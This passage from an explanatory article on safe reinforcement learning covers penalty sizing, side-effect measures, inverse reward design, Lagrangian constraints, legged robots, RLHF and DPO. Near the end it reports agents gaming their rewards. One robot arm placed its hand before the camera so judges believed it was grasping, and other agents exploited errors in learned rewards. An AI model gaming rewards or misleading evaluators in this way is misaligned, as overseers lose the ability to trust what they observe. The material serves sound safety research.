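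This worked well in their experiments. In a small grid with lava, the agent learned larger penalties when its actions failed more often, and took longer, safer paths. They also tested it on a hard version of a task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robots for safety research. The robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and touching a hazard ended the run. The comparison included an ordinary algorithm and two that enforce an explicit limit on violations, here set to zero. All three earned high returns but kept hitting hazards. The agent with the learned penalty hit far fewer and still reached the goal, though its returns were lower.

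The advantage depends on hazards that end the run. In the original task, where the robot can pass through a hazard and carry on, the same agent was still safer than the others during training but struggled to collect reward. This limits the method's usefulness for the delivery robot, which breaks a shelf and then completes its delivery. The idea is still in development. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the gap between the lowest and highest values as the whole method.

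A penalty of the right size guarantees that the best policy is safe, but training may still fail to find that policy. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes an agent that was penalized for entering water hazards on a grid. The agent learned to shuffle between two or three squares near the start, so it avoided the water but often failed to reach the goal. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest hazard to its observations, the agent learned the best policy under the same reward.

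Researchers still set penalties by hand. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty that varies by environment, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents whose penalties are set to 1 and 1,000.

### Labels and degrees of harm

Both calculations set the size of a penalty but don't correct the other errors in hand-written penalties. Somebody still has to mark the unsafe states. If nobody marks broken glass as unsafe, the Minmax penalty for broken glass is zero.

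The calculations also treat all hazards as equally bad. Suppose one route carries a 2% chance of breaking a vase and another a 1% chance of injuring a child. A policy that minimises the total chance of an unsafe ending takes the second route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest multiplying the calculated penalty by a different weight for each hazard. That would bring back the coefficients the method was meant to remove, but they would now express how bad one harm is compared with another. People may find that easier to judge than the size of a penalty in points.

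### Penalties on side effects

A general penalty on side effects covers hazards the designer didn't list, such as the vase. A penalty based on a simple measure of change has the problems that Amodei and colleagues described, such as an agent that resists changes made by other people. Later proposals base the penalty on what an action makes impossible.

Relative reachability compares the state after the agent's action with the state that would have followed if it had done nothing, and penalises the agent for making other states harder or impossible to reach. Moving a chair brings a small penalty because the robot can move it back, while breaking the shelf brings a large one because the robot can never again reach any state with an intact shelf. Attainable utility preservation uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. The agent estimates how well it could pursue each goal after the action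 and after doing nothing, and the penalty grows with the difference. Gains count as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

Neither measure separates harm from useful work. Handing over the parcel also closes off the states in which the robot still holds it, while an agent whose auxiliary goals concern only its own room gets no penalty for damage in the next one. The designer therefore still has to choose which goals to include and how heavily to weight the side-effect term against the task. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, describes this calibration as unsolved and warns that an agent with many cautious objectives may never act.

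Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from SafeLife, a grid game in which agents must build patterns of living cells without disturbing the patterns already there. The experimenters trained agents with a range of coefficients for the side-effect penalty. On one difficult task, pattern building, agents achieved either fairly high reward or low side effects, but never both, and all of them had a worse combined score than an agent that did nothing.

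### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, keeps the hand-written reward but changes how the agent interprets it. In a test room without glass, a delivery robot behaves the same whether the penalty for breaking glass is c = 0 or c = 500. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that the designer considers broken glass harmless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by the true reward:

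P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

The true return in training is what an agent following the written reward would earn, on average, under the true reward. The number β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule reverses the formula to give a probability for each possible true reward. The robot samples some of these rewards and plans for the worst one. With c = 500 among them, the short route could be worth 14 − 50 = −36 on average, so the robot goes around the shelf.

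"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid called Lavaland. The designer's training map contained dirt, grass and a target, while the test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. An agent that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava. An agent using inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers describing each square. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the sorting broke the simple link between the raw numbers and the reward. This made it harder for the agent to infer the reward and where to be uncertain about it. The method can protect against a forgotten hazard only if the hazard looks new to the agent.

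Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their agent would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs a reference point, because adding the same constant to every option can change which one looks safest. The researchers had to choose this point by experiment. Their tests used simple rewards and maps small enough to plan through exactly.

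*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies the same caution to actions the agent has never tried. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it considers it possible that some action leads to a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, a new scheme would gain the agent little and might lead to −L, so the agent avoids it. If its expected return falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a mentor. This one imaginary penalty covers every hazard the designer forgot, but the designer has to supply a mentor who can act safely whenever the agent hands over control.

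## The case for replacing penalties with explicit limits

A calculated penalty still expresses safety in points, whereas designers often know what rate of harm they would tolerate. The shop's owner may have no idea how many extra steps a broken shelf is worth, but be sure that breakages on more than 1% of deliveries would be unacceptable. With a constrained objective, the owner sets the 1% limit and the algorithm works out the size of the penalty.

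### The constrained problem

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function and a limit to the ordinary model. The cost function gives a number for each step, as the reward function does, but it measures only violations. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the agent has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

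where d is the limit. A problem can have several cost functions, each with its own limit. Extra reward cannot make up for breaking one.

For the delivery robot, the cost is 1 for a breakage and 0 otherwise, and d = 0.01. The reward covers only the delivery and the steps, so the short route earns 14 and the long route 10. If the robot takes the short route on a fraction p of its deliveries, it earns 10 + 4p on average and breaks the shelf on 0.1p of them. p can therefore be at most 0.1 under the limit. The best policy takes the short route on one delivery in ten and earns 10.4 on average.

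A fixed penalty cannot reliably produce this policy. The robot always takes the short route when c is below 40 and never takes it when c is above 40. At exactly 40 the routes tie, so one delivery in ten scores no better than any other mixture.

### How the algorithm finds the penalty

Most researchers solve such problems with the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and cost in one expression:

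L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, does the work of the penalty coefficient c, but the algorithm changes it during training. Two steps alternate:

1. Keep λ fixed and improve the policy, treating "reward minus λ times cost" as an ordinary reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will do.
2. Measure the policy's cost and update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

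The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit, falls while the policy is under it, and never drops below zero. Bista describes it as a learned penalty for violations.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and each round of training includes enough deliveries to measure the breakage rate. The robot starts on the short route, where it breaks the shelf 10% of the time. That is 0.09 over the limit, so λ rises by 9 per round. After five rounds λ is 45, and the long route is now better. The robot switches and breaks nothing, which puts the breakage rate 0.01 under the limit, so λ falls by 1 per round until it reaches 40 and the short route is better again. One round on the short route then raises λ by 9, and nine rounds on the long route bring it back down. The robot therefore spends one round in ten on the short route, which keeps its average breakage rate at the 1% limit. With a smaller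 step size η, λ swings less and settles at about 40, the threshold a designer would otherwise have to find by hand.

The multiplier changes when the shop changes. The table compares a fixed penalty of 50 with a limit of 1% in the four settings used earlier.

| Setting | Breakages with c = 50 | Breakages with the limit | Multiplier | Share of deliveries on the short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shop | 0% | 1% | 40 | 10% |
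| Breakage chance falls to 5% | 5% | 1% | 80 | 20% |
| Long route grows to 14 steps | 10% | 1% | 80 | 10% |
| Both changes | 5% | 1% | 160 | 20% |

The final multiplier also shows how much more reward the robot could earn if the owner relaxed the limit. In the original shop, raising the limit from 1% to 2% would let the robot take the short route twice as often and earn 0.4 points more per delivery, which is the multiplier of 40 times the 0.01 increase in the limit.

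The robot reaches the rate of one delivery in ten by alternating between two policies, each wrong on its own, so an engineer who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a robot that always takes the short route. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a third location. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do so.

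Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps updating its multipliers meets its limits in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward, even though it may never settle on one good policy. They therefore give the agent the current multipliers as an input and keep updating the multipliers after training. A delivery robot built this way would become more careful after a breakage and less careful after a long period without one.

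### Requirements and trade-offs

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that deep learning engineers should state non-negotiable requirements as constraints instead of using fixed penalties. They say a fixed penalty may miss the right solution, takes repeated training runs to tune, and makes it easy to weaken the requirement without anyone noticing.

Their example of a missed solution needs only one variable. The task is to make cos(x) as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some level such as 0.5. Since cos(x) falls and sin(x) rises as x grows, the answer is the largest x the limit allows, about 0.52. A designer using a fixed penalty would minimise cos(x) + c sin(x) instead. This curve bulges upwards between its ends, so its lowest point is always at one end:

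- If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) = 1 and the limit is broken.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin(x) = 0. This meets the limit with far more room than necessary, and cos(x) is as large as it can be.
- If c is exactly 1, both ends are equally good.

For the delivery robot, the right mixture of routes ties for best when the coefficient is 40, but here no value of c makes the right answer even tie for best. A robot can mix two routes over many deliveries, but a single trained network has only one set of parameters, so it cannot average two bad solutions in the same way.

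The plain Lagrangian method also fails on this example. Depending on the limit, x either oscillates around the answer or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier by making it respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. The damped method found the right answer at all eight levels they tried. The example is good evidence against fixed penalties, but it also shows that writing down a constraint does not guarantee that a simple algorithm will satisfy it.

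To show how much work tuning a penalty can take, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small image classifier that could keep at most 50% of its connections. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of them, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Five more runs, each halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, brought the figure to 50.5%, which was close enough to stop. The search took seven full training runs, whereas earlier work had met the same kind of requirement in one. Accuracy on the training data stayed above 99.9% in all seven runs, so poor coefficients mainly wasted computing time here.

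A second experiment showed a clearer difference in performance. A classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised one that came closest to the target. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the coefficients they had tried, and the researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. They argue that a coefficient often has to be almost exact, while a roughly right step size is enough.

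Their argument about accountability would hold even if tuning took no effort. Suppose an engineer lowers the delivery robot's penalty from 50 to 35. The change looks like routine tuning, yet breakages rise from none to one delivery in ten. To allow that under a constrained objective, the engineer would have to change the limit from "1%" to "10%", which anyone reading the specification would see. An inspector can also check a stated limit against the robot's record, but can't do the same with a coefficient of 35 because it doesn't specify a breakage rate.

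Ramirez and colleagues don't want to turn every objective into a constraint. They consider penalties suitable for mild preferences and for quantities with no meaningful threshold. They concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it in deployment, but point out that a penalty offers no better protection against this.

### Walking robots

The best evidence that limits save work comes from legged robots, where engineers have to keep joint angles, motor forces, body height and the way the feet land within bounds at the same time. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) estimate, from experience in the field rather than measurement, that a typical controller has ten or more reward terms and that tuning them often takes several months. The five earlier controllers they list used between 6 and 14 terms.

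Kim and colleagues use a reward with three terms, for following the commanded speed, using little motor torque and moving smoothly. They expressed every other requirement as one of 11 constraints. Some limit how often an event may happen, such as a body part other than a foot touching the ground. Others limit the average of a physical quantity, such as how fast a foot slides during contact. They trained controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms, and tested two of the four-legged ones outdoors on slopes, stairs and loose ground. In about 25 minutes of recorded walking, one robot stayed well within its limits on joint angle, speed and torque.

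The only reward coefficient the engineers retuned between robots was the one for torque, which varied thirtyfold even after a correction for mass. They also adjusted some of the limits. The small robots had to lift their feet 5 centimetres and the larger four-legged ones 7, and the engineers set the two-legged robot's hip range by watching videos of it walking. Three rewards and 11 constraints make 14 items, more than the 12 terms in the reward-only controller they built for comparison. But the engineers could look up or measure some limits, which they couldn't do with reward coefficients. For example, they could read a joint's maximum speed from the manufacturer's file or measure a foot's height with a ruler.

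Limits also carried over better from one robot to another. Kim and colleagues tuned both kinds of controller for the Raibo robot, then trained each on Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has different legs, without retuning. The constrained controller still followed commands well, but the reward-only controller followed them poorly and moved the robot's hips far from their normal position. The penalty that had kept Raibo's hips in place was too small relative to the other reward terms on the new robot.

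Kim and colleagues also recorded how they tuned a simpler walking task, in which the robot kept bumping its body, slipping and using the wrong gait. Tuning with penalties took nine rounds. They raised the penalty for body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000 before the contact stopped. A slipping penalty of 10,000 made the robot walk worse, so they cut it to 1,000, but a later penalty for the wrong gait brought some of the slipping back. Tuning with constraints took three rounds, one for each problem. This is a single case, run by the people who had developed the constrained method. An engineer who started with larger penalties would have needed fewer than nine rounds.

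The study's algorithm adds a logarithmic term to the objective for each constraint instead of using the Lagrangian method. Each term falls steeply as the cost approaches its limit, which keeps the policy away from that limit. The same two algorithm settings worked for all seven robots. Changing one of them tenfold in either direction made the controller too cautious or let it exceed a limit on unwanted body movement.

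*CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler method. Each violation reduces the robot's future reward by a fraction that grows with the size of the violation. If the fraction is 0.2, the robot keeps 80% of its later reward. Mathematically, this is the same as a 20% chance that the run ends there, but the simulated robot keeps walking and can learn to recover. Engineers need to change only a few lines of a standard algorithm.

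Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 constraint terms on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not exceed 3 newton-metres of torque. In simulation, their controller exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, while their version of an established constrained method exceeded it 8% of the time and earned less reward. On the real robot, their controller got past stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79% of attempts.

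The constraints worked only because the researchers let the robot break most of them while it was learning. When any violation ended all future reward, the robot learned nothing, since an untrained robot is always violating something. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore set by hand the largest share of future reward that a violation could remove. This was 100% for collisions and hard footfalls, and rose from 5% to 25% during training for everything else. These percentages are trade-offs, much like penalty coefficients. The designer sets a torque limit but not how often the robot may exceed it, so the 0.5% is a result of training rather than a limit the algorithm enforced.

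More recent work applies the approach to other robots and splits the objective in different ways. *LoComposition* (2026) keeps a four-legged robot within its operating limits and uses an energy term to determine its gait. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) sets constraints separately for training and deployment, so engineers can adjust them on a finished robot. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the penalties but adapts their weights automatically during learning.

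In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a 70-centimetre humanoid robot walk on less energy. They tested nine weights for an energy penalty and found no satisfactory balance, because small weights saved little energy and large ones made the robot fall. The Lagrangian method met an energy limit in simulation. On the real robot, the resulting controller used 1.7 watts, compared with 3.9 for the one trained with a penalty.

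Huang and colleagues trained with five energy limits, from 20 to 100 joules, and chose 60 as the best compromise between energy and stability. This search resembles penalty tuning, but a limit in joules has a physical meaning, which helps an engineer guess what value to try next. They also kept 12 hand-weighted reward terms, including a penalty for the robot hitting itself. When they tried to turn that penalty and two others into constraints, making five constraints in all, the robot fell sooner and never learned to meet the limit on self-collisions. They suspect that a two-legged robot has too few stable ways of moving to satisfy so many limits at once. The project therefore used a constraint for energy but still relied on a hand-written penalty to discourage self-collisions, which can physically damage the robot.

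### Choosing the cost and the limit

A constrained objective doesn't help with hazards nobody listed. If the cost function counts only broken shelves, the robot can knock over a vase without affecting the multiplier. Cost functions can also measure the wrong thing, as rewards can.

Someone also has to choose the limit, and a bad choice can do as much harm as a bad coefficient. Suppose a broken shelf is as bad as 50 extra steps. In the original shop, the robot should then always take the long route, worth 10 points. Instead, it breaks shelves as often as the 1% limit allows, earning 10.4 points but doing half a point of damage per delivery. With both changes to the shop, the limit is too strict, and the error is larger. The short route is now worth 14 − 0.05 × 50 = 11.5 points after counting the damage, but the limit restricts it to one delivery in five, and the average drops to 7.1.

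The choice between a penalty and a limit therefore depends on whether the designer knows how bad each breakage is or how many are acceptable. A fixed penalty lets the number of breakages vary with the floor plan, while a limit fixes that number and lets the penalty needed to meet it vary, here from 40 to 160. An owner who pays for replacement shelves knows what each breakage costs and is better served by a penalty. A safety regulation that allows a certain number of accidents sets a limit. For many harms people know neither figure, and some researchers try to infer limits from people's comparisons.

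In research, the limit is often arbitrary. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight standard safety tasks and plotted reward against cost. The curve's slope shows how much reward the agent gives up for a little more safety. The slope differed between tasks and between parts of the same curve, so tightening the limit can sacrifice almost no reward in one range and a great deal in another. A designer who picks a limit without seeing the curve cannot know how much reward the agent will lose.

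### Unstable multipliers

The multiplier responds to violations only after they have happened, and this delay can make training unstable. In the delivery example, a step size of 1,000 would raise λ by 90 after one round on the short route, and the robot would then need nine rounds on the long route to bring λ back down. With a very small step size, the robot would keep breaking shelves for hundreds of rounds before λ first reached 40. In both cases, the limit applies to the behaviour that training is meant to produce, so the robot can exceed it while learning. This matters much more if the robot learns in the shop than if it learns in a simulator.

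Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used a method from control engineering to damp the swings. The ordinary update reacts only to the running total of past violations. Theirs also reacts to the size of the current violation and how fast it is growing. It performed better on OpenAI's Safety Gym tasks, but it adds settings that someone has to choose.

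Spoor and colleagues compared this kind of controlled update with the ordinary one and with the best fixed multiplier, and found that none was consistently best. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the average cost was 9 with the ordinary update and 27 with the controlled one, which earned over three times as much reward. On a task that involved pushing a box, with a limit of 25, only the controlled update stayed within the limit. Engineers may therefore have to try several update rules to stay within a limit, which brings back some of the trial and error.

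Researchers disagree about how much tuning the multiplier needs. Huang and colleagues varied its learning rate a hundredfold and reached the same energy use each time. But *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, and that users often struggle to find a compromise. Ramirez and colleagues succeeded with 15 of 20 step sizes, but they were training a small classifier whose constraint could be measured exactly at every update. A reinforcement learning agent has to estimate its cost from a sample of runs, so random variation in those runs also affects its multiplier.

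Researchers are still working on this problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings with a more elaborate controller, though so far only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a harder version, where a neural network learns a separate multiplier for each state. Such a network can generalise wrongly and penalise safe states because they are near dangerous ones.

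In the Safety Gym experiment by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, agents trained with two constrained methods kept hitting hazards despite a cost limit of zero. That result is a warning about constrained methods, but zero is an unusual limit for the Lagrangian method. The cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, and how high it gets depends on the step size and the length of training. Kim and colleagues used small positive limits because they considered zero too hard to satisfy when chance plays a part.

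### Averages and rare disasters

A limit on expected cost is a limit on an average. If the robot makes 100 deliveries a day and breaks the shelf on 1% of them, it will break the shelf once a day on average, but three or more times on about 8% of days. The average also hides differences in severity. A cost of 1 on one run in a hundred gives the same average as a cost of 0.01 on every run, though the first may be a collapsed shelf and the second a scratch each time.

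*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) covers stricter limits, which let the designer limit bad runs that a good average would hide. A value-at-risk limit restricts how often the total cost may exceed a threshold, such as two breakages in a day. A conditional-value-at-risk limit restricts the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5% of days. A worst-case limit allows no run to exceed the threshold.

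No choice of limit solves the problem of harms too rare to appear in training. Suppose the owner allows one injury per million deliveries, and the robot has learned a policy that causes ten. In 100,000 practice deliveries, there is a 37% chance that nobody gets hurt. The measured cost would then be zero, the multiplier would not rise, and the robot would appear well within its limit.

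## The case for learning the objective from human comparisons

Writing a penalty means deciding how much each harm should subtract from the reward, and setting a limit means deciding how often a harm is tolerable. The shop's owner may not know either number but still recognise a bad delivery on sight. Researchers who favour learning from comparisons argue that people can judge behaviour more easily than they can write a formula for it, so an algorithm should infer the reward, penalties included, from people's judgements.

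In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. The method also had to work with non-expert judges and take little of their time. Their best-known example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which OpenAI described as "simple to judge but challenging to specify" in *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

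The researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a sum that included height, motor effort and backward motion, each with a hand-chosen weight. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. The backflip is evidence that learning from comparisons can work, but weaker evidence that it beats a careful hand-written reward, because the researchers made the comparisons and judged the elegance themselves.

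### The training loop

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's runs and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A supervised learning algorithm refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

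Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips that lasted one or two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest.

The fitting step uses the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) is the sum of predicted rewards over clip A, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = σ(R(A) − R(B))

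where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic curve. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −Σ [μ log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A)]

Here μ is 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B, and ½ for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives the delivery robot's clean short run 14 points and its long run 10. The difference of 4 means the model predicts a 98% chance that a judge picks the short run. If the judge does, the comparison adds only 0.018 to the loss. If the judge picks the long run, it adds 4.018, and training raises the long run's predicted reward relative to the short run's. When a judge keeps rejecting clips with broken glass, training therefore lowers the predicted reward for breaking it, so the model learns a penalty without anyone writing it by hand.

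People also sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability that the judge will choose either option at 95% and stops a single mistake from distorting the reward.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a way to save the judges' time. Three reward models were trained on different random samples of the comparisons. Ten times as many candidate pairs were drawn as were needed, and people saw the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The paper calls this disagreement a crude measure of uncertainty, and choosing pairs this way made the results worse on some tasks.

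### Training without a separate reward model

Developers of language models often use a shorter method. In the usual version of RLHF, the language model maximises the learned reward minus β times a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the model has moved from the one it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the fact that this problem has an exact solution. If π_ref is the starting model, the best policy π answers prompt x with text y with a probability proportional to

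π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the two language models remain, and training can adjust the new one directly. For a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) ÷ π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) ÷ π_ref(y₂|x)])

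If training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the formula with β = 1 gives the judge's choice a probability of 80%. With β = 0.1 it gives only 53%, so training keeps pushing the two answers' probabilities apart. Somebody still has to choose β, and the method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and short dialogues, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to code and more stable to train.

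### The founding experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested their loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used to score the results. In some runs, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips. In others, a program made the comparisons and always chose the clip with more of the hidden reward.

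| Task | Judge and comparisons | Result against training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | Person, 700 | Close on all eight |
| Eight robot tasks | Program, 1,400 | Slightly better overall |
| BeamRider, Pong | Program, 3,300 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Program | Close in the end, but slower |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Program | Never as good |
| Qbert | Person, 5,500 | Never passed the first level |
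| Enduro | Person, 5,500 | Better |

In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom scores. Human judges favoured any progress towards passing, which gave the agent something to learn from. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the researchers told judges to prefer clips where it stood upright, and the robot did much better than when a program judged the clips. The true reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. People gave better guidance than the written reward in both tasks, though each result with human judges comes from a single run.

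The robot tasks also tested whether comparisons can convey a penalty. In the standard versions, an attempt ends when the robot falls, which reveals to the agent that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and added a penalty to the hidden reward, so the agent could learn about the penalty only from the comparisons. The good results suggest that it did. But untrained robots fall often, so the judges had many falls to reject.

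In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. Their agents, which did not see the game score, beat plain imitation in seven of nine games and outplayed humans in two. The researchers also reported cases where the agent exploited errors in the learned reward.

### Comparisons in robotics since 2025

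Recent work on real robots keeps the comparisons but changes how researchers collect and use them. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reinforcement learning algorithm usually paired with a learned reward needs too much practice for a physical robot. It also considers a single overall judgement too ambiguous. In one task, for example, a robot arm moves toast to a plate with a spatula, and one run may use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast.

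Robots that learned to set a table from success labels alone put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. One method instead has human judges name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two runs on each. The reward model then scores every quality separately. The policy learns to reproduce past runs given their scores, and an operator later sets high scores as its target. Across four real tasks, the method did 38 percentage points better on average than the next best one.

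A judge comparing two runs of the delivery robot could say that one was faster and the other more careful without deciding how many extra steps are worth taking to protect a shelf. The operator would still have to decide that when choosing which scores to ask for.

Other researchers train one reward model for many tasks to avoid collecting new comparisons for each one. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. It generates the comparisons automatically, ranking a successful demonstration above a failed attempt, a video of the requested task above one of a different task, and a video played forwards above the same video partly rewound. In the paper's policy-learning experiments, robots succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often with Robometer as with the best alternative.

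These comparisons mostly concern progress on the task. Torne and colleagues object that rewards based on progress ignore how the robot did the job. A delivery could count as complete even if the robot broke a shelf on the way. General reward models also make mistakes in unfamiliar settings. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on videos of real robots and found that their performance varied widely and unevenly across robots and scenes. It also reports that even small reward errors can affect what a policy learns.

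A third source of comparisons is the operator who takes over when a robot goes wrong. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) pairs the operator's action with one the policy would have taken and treats the operator's as better. This raised the average success rate by 24.5% on five real tasks. *OHP-RL* (2026) also treats interventions as preferences and was tested on three tasks with a real robot arm.

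### Correcting the reward and measuring doubt

A flawed hand-written penalty stays in place until a designer notices and edits the formula. When people compare clips throughout training, a judge can reject a new way of exploiting the reward as soon as it appears in a clip. Christiano and colleagues tested whether this matters by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played endless identical rallies. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

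Feedback can also repair an existing hand-written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction. Judges compare runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method is biased toward lowering the worse run's reward, because most hacks exploit something the designer rewarded too highly.

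The tests included the traffic simulation in which cars learned to block a ramp. Another used a pandemic reward that left out the political damage lockdowns cause, so the policy kept strict rules even when infections were low. The repaired rewards did at least as well as rewards learned from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons. But a program with access to the true reward supplied the judgements, and human judges may overlook the same harm that the designer forgot. On the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward made the results worse, and language models have the same problem.

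Another advantage of comparisons over a written coefficient is that they can reveal uncertainty about the objective. If several reward models fit the same comparisons but disagree about a new clip, the comparisons don't determine how to score it, and the system can ask a person. A written penalty of 50 doesn't reveal this uncertainty, because it looks the same whether the designer measured it or guessed it.

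Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use this disagreement to choose questions about runs that never took place. Language models propose a short list of measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. The method then makes up pairs of outcomes and selects those on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree most. When a program judged the pairs, the method needed no more comparisons than one that used real runs. A designer could therefore ask about an accident without causing one, provided the accident affects a listed feature.

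Measuring uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make an agent cautious. Christiano and colleagues trained their agent on the average of several reward models, so disagreement among the models affected which clips people were shown but did not discourage the agent from taking risks. An agent using inverse reward design, by contrast, plans for the worst case among the plausible reward functions.

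### What the judges can see

Learning from comparisons depends on judges who can see what matters. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the judges approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the picture to show depth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert were too confusing to judge, which may explain the failure on the first level. Contact force, which mattered for the care robots, is even harder to see.

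### How people choose

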